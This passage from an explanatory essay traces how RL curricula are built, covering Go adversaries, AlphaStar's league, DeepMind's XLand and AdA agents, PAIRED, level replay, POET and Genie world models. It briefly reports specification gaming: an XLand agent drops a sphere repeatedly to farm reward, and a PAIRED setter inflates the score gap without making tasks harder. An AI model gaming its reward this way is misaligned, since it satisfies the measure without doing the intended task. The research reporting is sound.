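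The nine rounds of attack and defence are the closest available test, and the results are discouraging. KataGo learned to beat every earlier adversary but still lost to new ones. The method was weaker than a league in one important respect, because each adversary continued from the previous one and the attacks may have stayed too similar, whereas AlphaStar's resets forced its exploiters to search again. However, the adversary behind the new attack on the final program had started separately, from an early stage before the cyclic attack existed, and it still found another cyclic attack. More resets might therefore have produced many variations on the cyclic attack without covering them all. KataGo's developer expects any one adversary to stop after finding one or two weaknesses, because once it is winning, its training gives it no incentive to find others.

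The computing power needed to find weaknesses is another obstacle. Nine of AlphaStar's twelve agents were exploiters, so they used about three times as much training hardware as the main agents. In the nine rounds on Go, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them, yet Tseng and colleagues still identify the supply of attacks as the bottleneck. They think a program might become fully robust if it could train on enough different attacks, which would require a way to find them with less computing power.

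AlphaStar's record is also a reason not to expect too much from exploiters. Exploiters made its main agents much stronger, but people still beat it with the cannon rush, and Huang and colleagues found that exploiters become less effective as their targets improve. In Go, exploiters would probably have removed the easiest attacks and made the remaining ones harder to find. Wu observes that people can usually understand why a ring of stones is vulnerable after a few examples, while a neural network seems to need examples of nearly every variation. As long as that is true, a league can protect an agent only against weaknesses similar to those its exploiters have found.

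## XLand: one agent trained across millions of generated games

AlphaStar's agents faced new strategies throughout their training, but they only played StarCraft. In XLand, DeepMind varied the game as well as the opponents. Stooke and colleagues wrote a program that generates games and the worlds to play them in, and trained each agent to play all of them with a single network. They tested the agents on games that had not appeared in training, including simple versions of hide-and-seek and Capture the Flag.

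### Worlds, goals and co-players

An XLand task consists of a world, a goal for each player and a set of co-players, the policies that control every player except the agent in training.

The program builds each world out of tiles, with floors at up to six heights and ramps between them. It then scatters movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Players can pick up objects, and each player carries one of two gadgets. One freezes an object for five seconds, and the other removes an object or a player for three seconds and then returns it to its starting point.

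Goals are made of predicates, short statements about the world that are either true or false at any moment. XLand has only four relations to build them from: one thing can be near another, see it, hold it or be on a floor of a certain colour. With nine kinds of object, two references to players and five floor colours, this gives 212 predicates. The program joins predicates with "and" to make an option, and joins options with "or" to make a goal. For example, a goal might have these two options:

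- The player holds the purple sphere (φ₁) and is near the yellow sphere (φ₂).
- The player is near the yellow sphere (φ₂) and sees the opponent (φ₃), and the opponent is not holding the yellow sphere (φ₄).

Each φ is 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false, and the player's reward at each step is

r = max[min(φ₁, φ₂), min(φ₂, φ₃, φ₄)].

The minimum requires every predicate in an option to be true, and the maximum requires only one option to be satisfied. Suppose the player stands beside the yellow sphere with empty hands and sees an opponent whose hands are also empty. Then r = max[min(0, 1), min(1, 1, 1)] = 1. If the opponent grabs the yellow sphere, φ₄ becomes 0 and so does the reward. The player then has to fetch the purple sphere or get the yellow one back.

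Hide-and-seek needs only one predicate for each player:

- **Seeker:** see(me, opponent)
- **Hider:** not(see(opponent, me))

An agent receives its own goal in coded form and a first-person image of 72 × 96 pixels. It cannot see the other players' goals or its own reward, so it has to work out from the image whether it has succeeded.

Co-players can change a task even if the world and the goals stay the same. If a player can score by holding either of two spheres and a co-player takes one, the best plan is to go for the other. If the co-player tags everyone it sees, the best plan may be to stay out of sight or tag it first.

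A world of 9 × 9 tiles has more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts, before any objects are placed in it. There are more than 10¹⁸ possible goals with three options of three predicates each, which makes more than 10³⁷ two-player games. The real variety is smaller, because a goal about a purple sphere takes the same skills as one about a yellow sphere. The researchers therefore rejected any training game that matched a held-out test game after a change of colours. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation trained on 3.4 million tasks, which combined about 700,000 games with 4,000 worlds.

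### Three loops of training

Most of these tasks are useless to any particular agent because they are too easy or too hard. The training method deals with this through three loops, each slower than the one inside it:

1. Over seconds, reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's network on its current tasks.
2. Over hours, a filter chooses new tasks for each agent, while population-based training adjusts the filter and replaces weaker agents.
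3. Over days, a new generation of agents learns from the best agent of the previous one.

The filter, which Stooke and colleagues call dynamic task generation, works by trying out each proposed task. The agent makes ten attempts at it, and a control policy that acts at random makes another ten. The agent trains on the task only if the results pass three tests. With the paper's example thresholds, on a scale from 0 to 900, they are:

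- **The task is not too easy:** Pr[R > 450] < 0.1, where R is the agent's score. With ten attempts, this means that the agent never scores above 450.
- **The task is not too hard:** Pr[R > R₀ + 2] > 0.9, where R₀ is the random policy's score. The agent has to win by more than 2 points in all ten comparisons.
- **Luck is not enough:** the average of R₀ is below 5.

Here is how the tests would treat three tasks in which the agent has to be near a purple sphere, with invented scores:

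| Where the sphere starts | Agent's scores | Random policy's average | Not too easy | Not too hard | Luck not enough | Use for training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the player | 880 to 900 | 120 | Fails | Passes | Fails | No |
| On a platform that nobody can reach | 0 | 0 | Passes | Fails | Passes | No |
| Upstairs and out of sight | 30 to 400 | 1 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Yes |

Once the agent regularly scores above 450 on tasks like the third, the filter rejects them and harder ones take their place.

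Thresholds that help a beginner may hold back a stronger agent, so each agent has its own. Population-based training evolves these thresholds, as it evolved the rewards in Capture the Flag. A weaker agent copies a stronger agent's thresholds and current tasks, and each copied threshold has a 50% chance of changing slightly.

The researchers had used a similar filter to make the worlds more interesting. They started with an open room and a single agent that had to find one object. The program repeatedly altered a world at random and kept the new version if the agent succeeded in at least one but fewer than half of 100 attempts. As the agent improved, the worlds came to include long routes, forks, hidden objects and narrow paths that were easy to fall off.

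In the slowest loop, each new generation starts with a fresh network. For its first 4 billion steps, training also pushes it to act like the best agent of the previous generation, except when it is already earning reward. That agent also joins the pool of co-players, which began with one policy that never moves and one that acts at random. With one agent added per generation, even the fifth generation had only four trained co-players. The final generation trained for 200 billion steps, which would take over six weeks at the reported speed of about 50,000 steps a second.

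### Self reward-play and the goal-attention network

The filter cannot help an agent that does no better than chance, because every task then fails the second test. Ordinary rewards also discourage early exploration, because an agent that happens to be in a rewarding position may lose its reward if it moves anything.

For the first two generations, the researchers therefore used "self reward-play", in which the reward at step t is |rₜ − rₜ₋₁|. The agent scores whenever its goal becomes true or stops being true. If the goal is to be near the purple sphere, the agent scores when it reaches the sphere, when it moves away and when it returns. Stooke and colleagues compare this to self-play in which one agent takes turns on both sides. Self reward-play teaches an agent to affect the world but not to keep a goal satisfied, so the later generations used the ordinary reward.

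The network also has a part designed for goals with several options. A player can always ignore all the options but one, so the best possible score on a whole goal g is at least as high as the best possible score on any single option gᵢ:

V*(g) ≥ maxᵢ V*(gᵢ).

The goal-attention network (GOAT) estimates the future reward for the whole goal and for each of its options. If the estimate for one option is higher than the estimate for the whole goal, the network acts as if that option were its goal. In one test, an agent was taking a black pyramid to an orange floor when a yellow sphere came into view. Its estimate for a different option, putting the pyramid near the sphere, rose sharply, and it took the pyramid there instead.

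The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argued in *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained* (2021) that this is much less impressive than it looks, because the designers had built the "or" structure of the goals into the network. The criticism is fair, since the agent learned to estimate the value of each option but people supplied the idea of comparing them.

### Measuring progress when scores are not comparable

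An agent might score 880 on a task where the sphere is close by, while the best possible score in a fight over a single cube might be 100. An average over all tasks would mostly measure performance on tasks where high scores are possible. Stooke and colleagues therefore normalise an agent's score on each game by dividing it by the best score that a mixture of known agents can guarantee, which they calculate as a Nash equilibrium. They then take percentiles of the agent's normalised scores across tasks. If the 10th percentile is 82%, the agent's normalised score is at least 82% on nine tasks out of ten.

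Suppose a specialist scores 100% on six games out of ten and nothing on the rest, while a generalist scores 60% on all of them. Both average 60%, but their percentiles are very different:

| | 10th percentile | 50th percentile (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0% | 100% |
| Generalist | 60% | 60% |

One agent counts as better than another only if it Pareto dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good at every percentile from 0 to 50 and strictly better at one or more. Neither of these two agents dominates, so neither would replace the other in the population. If the generalist improved to 100% on every game, it would dominate. The rule prevents an agent from taking over by getting better at easy games while getting worse at hard ones. In practice, population-based training compared only the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles. In the first two generations it instead used participation,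 the share of tasks on which an agent scores at all.

The median can exceed 100% because the known agents are not perfect players. If the best mixture of them gets 300 on a game and a new agent gets 336, the new agent's normalised score is 112%. During training, the best agent of each generation joined the comparison group, which raised the standard for the next. The published test results used a fixed group of agents from earlier in the project, some of which had trained only on simpler versions of XLand, so 100% on the test is not an especially high standard.

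### Results on new games

The test set combined 1,678 pairs of worlds and games with seven co-players, which made 11,746 tasks. Most of the improvement after the second generation was in how well the agents played, since they could already score something on most tasks:

| | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 91% | 95% |
| 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Median | 79% | 112% |

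The researchers found that the remaining 5% of tasks were impossible even for people. Most required the agent to make another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and in one, a bug had placed the object out of reach. The final agent scored on all the other tasks in the set. However, participation is very easy to achieve because it takes only one rewarded step out of 900. The 10th percentile is much better evidence of general ability.

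Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 tasks by hand, many of them unlike anything the generator would produce. The final agent scored on 36 and averaged 585 out of 900 across all 42, or at least 65% of the best possible result. In hide-and-seek, it moved away from the seeker and often kept a ramp between them. In the cube version of Capture the Flag, it usually found its way back to base, which the previous generation's agent often failed to do.

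Another task rewarded the agent when a sphere was neither in its hands nor touching the floor at the bottom of a slope. The fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted and dropped the sphere, scoring while it was in the air. This is a mild case of specification gaming. The fifth-generation agent found a better solution, closer to what the designers intended. It threw the sphere up the slope and blocked it with its body, often trapping it against a wall for the rest of the attempt.

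The agent sometimes succeeded by trying things until something worked. In a world with no ramp to the upper floor, it threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab and walked up it. In a puzzle with three cubes, it rearranged them for most of a minute and stopped when they happened to satisfy the goal. Recognizing that the goal was met takes some skill, since the agent cannot see its reward, but this kind of trial and error is not planning. The researchers say the throwing may just be a habit of moving objects around when the agent has no better response.

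The agent failed mostly in situations that the generator had ruled out. The generator never made places that a player could not get out of, and when the researchers put a chasm between the agent and an object, the agent fell in and stayed there. Training worlds never required players to build ramps, and the agent failed when it needed several. It also could not lead a co-player to a particular floor, even when the co-player was programmed to follow it. The agent would have had to experiment with the co-player's behaviour to discover that it was being followed, but it experimented only with objects.

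Some of these gaps closed quickly with practice. The researchers trained the agent for another 100 million steps, or about 30 minutes, on each of several hand-written tasks, and compared it with a new agent that had the same amount of training:

| Agent | Average score as a share of 900 |
|---|---|
| New agent after 30 minutes | 9% |
| XLand agent without extra training | 39% |
| XLand agent after 30 minutes | 77% |

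On most of the tasks, the new agent never scored. The XLand agent learned to lead the follower to the right floor in the easier version of that task. Stooke and colleagues put the average improvement at 340%, but the average score only doubled, so some tasks must have started from very low scores. All of these tasks used XLand's objects, controls and physics, so the results are not evidence that the skills would be useful elsewhere.

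### Did the curriculum come from rivals or from the filter?

Stooke and colleagues removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed. In the early stage, an agent trained with the full method scored on 84% of tasks after 16 billion steps. Removing either the filter or self reward-play lowered this considerably, and without both the agent learned nothing useful. For later generations, they measured the effect on the 10th percentile after 20 billion steps:

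| Parts removed | Effect on the 10th percentile |
|---|---|
| Population-based training | About 20% lower |
| Population-based training and the goal-attention network | About another 30% lower |
| The filter alone | About 65% lower |

The filter mattered most in this comparison. Training in generations also helped, since the fifth generation did better than the fourth even when the fourth kept training for just as long.

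No experiment removed the co-players, so there is no comparable figure for their effect. But they did affect the curriculum. From the third generation on, the filter increasingly selected stronger co-players and more competitive games, although nobody had programmed it to. Even a few co-players can create many different problems, because each can pursue any goal it is given.

But the rivals in XLand were frozen copies from earlier generations, and new ones were added only when a generation ended. Unlike the manifesto's rivals, they could adapt to the agent at most once per generation, while the filter adapted throughout training. This suggests that the filter produced most of the curriculum, and that rivals were one of the elements it could select.

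The researchers saved 13 versions of the final agent during training, then played every pair against each other at hide-and-seek in 1,000 worlds. Later versions were better at both hiding and seeking, and progress alternated between the two roles, as it might in an arms race. But these versions had never trained against one another or played hide-and-seek in training. Stooke and colleagues think the skills came from other games, for example ones in which the agent had to see a player who was busy with something else.

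### How open-ended was it?

The paper calls the learning process "potentially" open-ended because it has no fixed measure to maximise. Each generation raises the standard for the next, so an agent can't reach a final score. DeepMind adds that the process is limited only by the network and the range of tasks XLand can express.

The range of possible games is a serious limit. People chose the four relations, the objects, the two gadgets and the physics, and none of these changed during training. The test games, which served as the model for the training games, had at most three options with three predicates each. The number of such games is huge but finite, and no score can exceed 900. If agents ever played all of them perfectly, no new agent could dominate the old ones, and progress would end even with a moving standard.

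The agents were still far from that point after five generations, but their failures show that the limit already mattered. The filter can only choose among tasks that the generator proposes. It could make the agent better at navigating worlds with ramps, but it could not teach the agent to avoid pits, because no training world had any. Someone would have had to change the generator to add them.

### How readers saw the result in 2021

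The results attracted a lot of attention among people who forecast AI progress or work on alignment. Daniel Kokotajlo shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong, in a post titled *DeepMind: Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play*, and compared the agent to GPT-1, the first and weakest of OpenAI's GPT language models. He expected an agent equivalent to GPT-3 after about two more papers and a few tenfold increases in computing power, which frightened him. The network was tiny by the standards of language models, with about 3.5 million parameters by one reader's estimate. Kokotajlo noted that this was fewer than the synapses in a fruit fly's brain.

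Commenters replied that XLand's physics never changed, that the goals used only simple logic, and that the agent often tried things at random instead of planning. Kokotajlo answered that humans had also evolved under a single set of physical laws, and that a larger agent with more training would probably handle more complicated goals.

1a3orn called the agent unprecedentedly general for reinforcement learning, but guessed that it was probably much stupider than a mouse. 1a3orn also predicted that a slightly wider range of training worlds would fix failures such as those with ramps. In *Proposal*, Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner suggested systematically measuring how an agent's ability to handle new tasks depends on the complexity of the problems, as researchers had already done for the effect of size on language models.

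Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, was more cautious in *Alignment Newsletter #159* (2021). He thought the agents had learned general strategies for a specific class of games. He predicted that they would fail in any environment that did not closely resemble XLand, and at goals that the predicates can't express, such as moving all the pyramids near each other. In his view, an agent copes with new values of a feature only if that feature varied during training. This would explain why XLand's agents adapted to new tasks more easily than OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, which had trained on a single objective and developed fewer than ten strategies.

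Kokotajlo was right that much more capable general agents would soon follow, but they did not come from making XLand's agents larger. The most capable agents in 2026 are built on language models, which learn about the world from text before they learn to act. A commenter on 1a3orn's post, who had worked on simpler simulated environments for OpenAI, came closer to predicting this. The commenter doubted that anyone could afford to build worlds realistic enough for agents to learn everything from scratch, and suggested starting with a pretrained language model and stating the goals in ordinary language.

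Shah's reading has proved more accurate as a description of the agents themselves. Their successor, AdA, also stayed within XLand, but its training replaced the hand-written filter tests with task selection based on regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's own.

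## AdA: choosing tasks by regret and learning within minutes

AdA's main method of choosing tasks grew out of research that treats the choice as a game between the agent and a rival program that sets its tasks. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named this problem "unsupervised environment design" in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. A developer leaves some features of an environment open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and the program fills them in to suit the agent's current ability.

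### Rewarding the setter for regret

A setter that earns reward whenever the agent fails does best by setting impossible tasks. In a maze, for example, it can wall off the goal. Rewarding the setter for the agent's regret avoids this, because the regret on an impossible task is zero.

Calculating regret exactly requires the best achievable score, which is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues estimated regret with a method called PAIRED, which trains two agents, a protagonist and an antagonist, on the same levels. The protagonist is the agent that the developer wants to improve. If the protagonist scores P on a level and the antagonist scores A, the estimated regret is A − P. The setter and the antagonist learn to increase this difference, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

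Here is how two kinds of setter would judge three levels, with invented scores that are higher when an agent reaches the goal sooner:

| Level | Protagonist's score (P) | Antagonist's score (A) | Setter's reward for failure (−P) | Setter's reward for regret (A − P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Wall with one gap | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

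The setter rewarded for failure walls off the goal, while the one rewarded for regret chooses the wall with a gap. The second setter would also choose the gap over a long maze that only the antagonist can solve, because the antagonist takes longer in the maze and might score only 0.5. Regret therefore favours the easiest task that the protagonist can't yet do. Once the protagonist gets through the gap reliably, the regret on that level falls towards zero and the long maze becomes the better choice.

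Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on human-designed mazes. In one, Labyrinth, PAIRED's agents reached the goal in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for agents whose setter earned reward when they failed and 0% for agents trained on random levels. In another maze, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 18% of attempts and the others in none.

If the setter and both agents reach a Nash equilibrium in which the setter and antagonist play their best joint response, the protagonist's policy minimizes its largest regret across all levels. But training may never reach such an equilibrium, and the accuracy of the regret estimate depends on the antagonist's skill. If both agents fail on a solvable level, the estimated regret is zero and the setter has no incentive to choose that level.

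In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found another problem when they used PAIRED in a car-racing game. The setter produced simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the protagonist drove badly even on easy ones. This is specification gaming, because the setter increased the difference between the two scores without making the tracks more challenging.

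### Prioritised level replay

A setter can also choose among levels instead of building them. In prioritised level replay, which Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020) introduced in *Prioritized Level Replay*, a generator produces levels at random and the algorithm decides which ones the agent should play again. It scores each level by how badly the agent predicted its own reward there. If the agent expects a future reward of V, receives r and then expects V′, the error is

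δ = r + γV′ − V.

With γ = 1, an agent that expects 10 points, receives 1 and then expects only 4 more has an error of −5. The algorithm combines each error with those that follow it, ignores the sign of the result and averages these values over the level. Errors are small on levels that the agent has mastered, and also on levels that it always fails, because it learns to expect failure. Large errors tend to come from levels that the agent sometimes solves.

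Scores go out of date as the agent improves, so the algorithm also favours levels that the agent hasn't played for a while. Suppose three levels, ranked by score, have weights of 1, ½ and ⅓. By score alone, the third would get 18% of the replays. Now suppose a fifth of the choice depends on the time since each level was last played. If the agent last played the third level 80 episodes ago and the other two 10 episodes ago, the third level's share rises to 0.8 × 18% + 0.2 × 80% = 31%.

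The version that AdA's designers adapted comes from *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*. It has the agent play new random levels only to score them, and trains it only on levels selected for replay. On copies of 20 Formula One tracks, this version did better than the original despite training on half as much data. In mazes, both versions did better after 250 million steps than PAIRED did after 3 billion.

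This result is surprising given the view that a curriculum needs a clever rival, because the generator was random and learned nothing. PAIRED's setter has to learn by trial and error while the agents keep changing, whereas replay can respond as soon as a score changes. Jiang and colleagues compare replay to how AlphaStar's league chose past opponents, with old levels in place of old players. They also warn that replay depends completely on the levels the generator proposes.

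### POET: terrains that evolve with their walkers

POET, a system from Uber AI Labs, makes new tasks by altering old ones. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) used it to evolve obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers. The courses begin as flat ground, and mutations add gaps, stumps and rough surfaces. POET keeps a new course if it is challenging but the walkers seem likely to make progress on it with more training. Each course has its own walker, which POET replaces if a walker from another course does better there.

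These transfers were essential. Wang and colleagues took courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new walkers on a series of courses that led directly to them. The new walkers could not solve the hardest of POET's courses, which fits Lehman and Stanley's earlier argument for indirect routes.

POET produces a collection of specialists, whereas PAIRED and prioritised level replay train one agent for all levels. Wang and colleagues expected POET to continue only as long as the range of environments and the computing power allowed. *Enhanced POET* (2020), which describes its successor, adds that the original still had difficulty balancing creativity with optimisation.

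### Hidden rules and repeated trials in XLand 2.0

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* introduced XLand 2.0, the environment in which AdA trained. XLand 2.0 keeps XLand's 3D worlds and first-person view but adds production rules, which replace some objects with others when a condition holds. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple pyramid when the two come near each other.

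In a test task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the player has to hold a black cube, but there isn't one at the start. One pair of objects turns into the cube, while another pair destroys objects the player needs. The rules are hidden, so the player has to experiment to find the right pair.

A player gets several trials at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets between trials but AdA's memory does not, so if AdA finds the wrong pair in the first trial, it can avoid that pair in the second. During training, which uses one to six trials per task, reinforcement learning adjusts the network to make better use of this memory. This is called meta-reinforcement learning, because the agent learns a way of learning. When AdA gets a new task after training, the network's weights stay fixed and it learns only through its memory.

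That memory is a Transformer, the kind of network used in language models. It covers about 1,800 steps, or four minutes of play. A standard recurrent network of the same total size, which compresses the past into a running summary, failed to adapt. Letting the recurrent network look up selected earlier moments recovered most of the Transformer's advantage.

XLand 2.0 allows at least 10⁴⁰ different tasks, but AdA's training tasks came from a pool of 25 billion, which the researchers generated in advance by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. AdA trained on at most about a twentieth of these tasks, because its 100 billion training steps allow only 1.3 billion trials, even if every trial is the shortest length.

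They tried two ways of choosing tasks from the pool:

- **No-op filtering** adapts XLand's original filter. It compares AdA with a policy that does nothing instead of one that acts at random, and it also requires AdA's scores to vary between attempts.
- **Prioritised level replay** keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks with large prediction errors. A fifth of the time, AdA trains on a task from the archive. Otherwise it tries a new one without training on it, and the new task enters the archive if its error is larger than the smallest one there.

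To choose which tasks to replay, the researchers counted only the agent's errors in predicting reward in the last trial. An agent that is still experimenting will predict its reward badly even if it is doing the right thing, but a large error in the last trial suggests that it has failed to work out the task.

As in the original XLand, AdA began training by imitating a teacher, a technique called distillation. The teacher was a smaller network that had already trained for 25 billion steps. Large networks depended on distillation. A Transformer with 265 million parameters did clearly better than one with 23 million with a teacher, but much worse without one.

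### How quickly AdA learns compared with people

The researchers compared AdA with 100 people on 30 hand-written tasks that AdA had not trained on. Each person practised on 23 other tasks and then played each test task with one, two, three, five or eight trials. AdA's median score rose with the number of trials at least as steeply as people's. Some players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the rates of improvement are easier to compare than the scores.

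But AdA learns new tasks about as fast as a person only after training. Its 100 billion training steps correspond to more than 400 years of continuous play with XLand's objects and rules, while the human players had only the practice tasks. AdA improved with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 test tasks, but the same program generated both these and its training tasks.

People could solve a few of the hand-written tasks that AdA could not. In one of these, Spacer Tool, the player has to bring two objects together, but lifting or touching them destroys them. The solution is to push them with a third object. Situations that require such a tool are extremely rare in XLand, and AdA still failed after a human expert demonstrated the solution by controlling its body for the first trial. In a simpler task, AdA tended to go to a black cube instead of the correct yellow one, but after one demonstration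 it went to the yellow cube.

AdA did better than people on the Small Workstation task when all the rules were visible, probably because the task requires precise handling of eight objects on a high plateau. However, its exploration was less sophisticated than its scores suggest. AdA is told how many trials it will get, but it scored the same in the first trial whether it had one or eight. A player with eight trials could often give up some early reward to learn more, but AdA showed no sign of doing so.

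### The effects of curriculum, size and variety

From the first trial onwards, both ways of choosing tasks did much better than sampling the pool uniformly. Prioritised level replay beat no-op filtering, especially when AdA had many trials. Under both methods, the chosen tasks became more complex as AdA improved (they had more rules, for instance), although neither method selects for complexity directly.

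The researchers also varied the network, its memory and the tasks:

| What varied | Range | Effect on test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer size | 6 to 265 million parameters | Larger was better for the same number of training steps, but about 57 million was best for the same total computing power |
| Memory | 600 to 4,200 steps | Longer was better, even for the same computing power |
| Task pool | 200 million or 25 billion tasks | The larger pool was better, particularly for a larger network |
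| Worlds | One empty room or 4,000 varied worlds | In the room, scores fell above 42 million parameters. In the varied worlds, they rose up to at least 75 million |

The last comparison is the most informative about open-endedness. Both pools contained the same number of tasks, because the researchers gave the empty room thousands of different starting arrangements of objects. A larger network helped only when the tasks were varied enough. But the two sets of agents had different teachers, so the difference in results may not come entirely from the worlds.

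Training with more trials per task also let AdA keep learning for longer. When trained with up to six trials per task, it stopped improving after 13 trials. When trained with up to 24 and given a longer memory, it kept adapting for over 30 minutes.

### Partners instead of rivals

The main version of AdA played alone. The researchers trained another version on an equal mixture of one-player tasks and two-player tasks in which both players had the same goal. Its partners came from a pool that began with a policy acting at random and gained a copy of the current agent every 500 million steps.

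This version improved with more trials on almost 90% of held-out two-player tasks. In one hand-written task, a wall separates the players, who have to pass objects over it in a particular order. After a few trials, two copies of AdA learned to divide the work between them.

The researchers also chose 216 test tasks that one player could solve alone. On these tasks, two copies of AdA did much better than one copy with a partner that acted at random. They took this as evidence of division of labour, but it is weak evidence because a random partner can get in the way or trigger a rule that makes the task impossible.

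None of AdA's curriculum therefore came from competition between players. In the two-player version, the pool of partners improved along with AdA, which is the closest thing to the manifesto's account. Most of the curriculum came from task selection. Researchers often describe task selection as a game between a setter and an agent, but AdA's setter was a fixed procedure whose choices changed only because AdA's performance did. Even so, *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025), among other works, uses "autocurriculum" for environment design in general.

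### The plateau after about a month

Hughes and colleagues consider AdA open-ended only for a limited time. They say that an observer watching it train sees it acquire new abilities at first, but that this novelty starts to level off after about a month. They attribute this to the limited variety of the tasks and the size of the network, and think AdA would almost certainly stop being open-ended with ten times as much computing power.

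The original paper gives a different impression. Training took about five weeks, one for the teacher and four for AdA, and the researchers reported that AdA "had not reached convergence". Both accounts could be right, because an agent's scores can keep rising slowly after it stops showing new kinds of behaviour. The AdA team noted that progress had slowed for every network in its experiments on model size. But neither paper measured novelty over time, so one month is a rough estimate.

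The plateau makes more sense given how little the 10⁴⁰ tasks vary. XLand 2.0 has four shapes in three colours, and its goals and rules use only four relations: touching, near, holding and seeing. As in the original XLand, many tasks differ only in details such as colour and require the same skills.

Spacer Tool also shows that a task can be possible in XLand but contribute almost nothing to the curriculum. The rules permit tasks that require a tool, but random sampling produces so few that replay has almost none to select. Adding more tasks from the same generator would not change that proportion. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to level off for a similar reason, once its walkers can cross every terrain its settings allow.

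### What regret misses, and newer ways to choose tasks

Later research found that the usual estimates of regret can be poor guides to what an agent can learn. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested two common estimates in a simulated robot-navigation task. Neither reliably identified levels that the agent solved only sometimes, and both often favoured levels it had already mastered. The researchers suspected this was because an agent that sees little of its surroundings predicts its reward badly even on easy levels.

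AdA used a simpler estimate, which this analysis did not test. But the AdA paper notes that AdA's prediction errors usually grow as an agent earns more reward, so its estimate may have had a similar bias.

Rutherford and colleagues proposed choosing levels by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The first factor is the chance of a success to learn from, and the second is the room for improvement. If success scores 1 and failure 0, exact regret on a level that a perfect player always solves is 1 − p:

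| Success rate | Exact regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Their method tests the agent on thousands of random levels, keeps the most learnable ones, and trains the agent on a mix of those and new random levels. It did better than prioritised level replay in four environments, including a grid-based version of XLand. In the robot task, the advantage appeared mainly on the levels where each agent did worst, and average success was similar for all methods.

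Exact regret did about as well as learnability in the robot task when the researchers removed unsolvable levels in advance, so the main problem there was the regret estimates. But Rutherford and colleagues cite evidence that even exact regret can make training stagnate. For example, suppose a goal is behind one of three identical doors and the agent has time to open only one. The best policy for that level opens the right door, while an agent that has to guess succeeds a third of the time. Its regret stays at ⅔ however long it trains, so a setter that maximises regret may keep choosing a level from which the agent can learn nothing more. AdA has less of this problem because it gets repeated trials and can remember which doors it has tried.

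Rutherford and colleagues' learnability method applies only to tasks with a clear success or failure and no randomness in the environment. Testing thousands of levels takes extra computing power, and random sampling may find few useful levels in a very large task space.

Newer work tries to improve both how levels are scored and how they are generated. *TRACED* (2025) adds errors in predicting how the environment will change to its estimate of regret, and accounts for how practice on one level helps with others. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) returns to a setter that learns to build levels, as in PAIRED, but gives it more frequent feedback and a new regret estimate that better identifies difficult levels. The method consistently beat existing ones, especially in larger environments, where random sampling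 is least likely to work.

Researchers still do not agree on the best criterion for choosing tasks. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability, while *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) uses prioritised level replay on tasks inside a learned simulator. Such simulators could offer far more varied worlds than XLand's rules allow.

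## Genie and SIMA: training agents in worlds generated by a model

AdA apparently ran short of new abilities partly because XLand 2.0's tasks vary so little. Someone could add more shapes and rules by hand, but that brings back the manifesto's "problem problem". Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024) likewise say in *Genie 2* that a shortage of rich and varied environments has held back the training of general agents. DeepMind proposes using a neural network that learns from video how worlds look and behave, then generates new ones on request.

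Genie is a world model, a neural network trained to predict how an environment changes in response to actions. According to Google's *Ask a Techspert*, no game engine runs in the background. XLand's program tracks where every object is and draws the scene from that record. When a player bumps into a ball in a Genie world, the ball rolls only because the network predicts images in which it rolls.

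### Learning the controls from unlabelled video

Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Genie*, trained the first version on 30,000 hours of Internet video of 2D platform games, in which a character runs and jumps between ledges. The videos don't record which buttons the players pressed, so Genie had to work out for itself what a player can control. It has three parts:

- The **video tokeniser** compresses each frame into a grid of codes from a vocabulary of 1,024.
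- The **latent action model** labels the change from each frame to the next with one of eight codes, called latent actions.
- The **dynamics model**, by far the largest part, predicts the next frame from the earlier frames and the latent action.

In training the latent action model, an encoder receives the past frames and the next one, and picks one of the eight codes. A decoder then tries to reconstruct the next frame from the past frames and that code. The code carries only three bits, far too few to describe an image, so it helps the decoder most when it conveys what can't be predicted from the past frames. If a character is running towards a gap, for example, the decoder can predict the scenery but not whether the player is about to jump.

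Once Genie is trained, a person gives it a starting image, such as a photograph or a sketch, and picks a code from 0 to 7 at each step. Nobody knows in advance what each code does, but its meaning stays the same across worlds. Bruce and colleagues compare learning the codes to learning the buttons on a new controller.

To check that the buttons matter, they generated clips twice, once with actions inferred from a real video and once with random actions, and computed

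Δ = PSNR(x, x̂) − PSNR(x, x̂′).

Here x is the real frame, x̂ and x̂′ are the two generated frames, and PSNR measures in decibels how closely two images match. If the actions had no effect, Δ would be 0. In one version of Genie, Δ was 1.91 after four frames, so random actions raised the squared error by roughly 55%.

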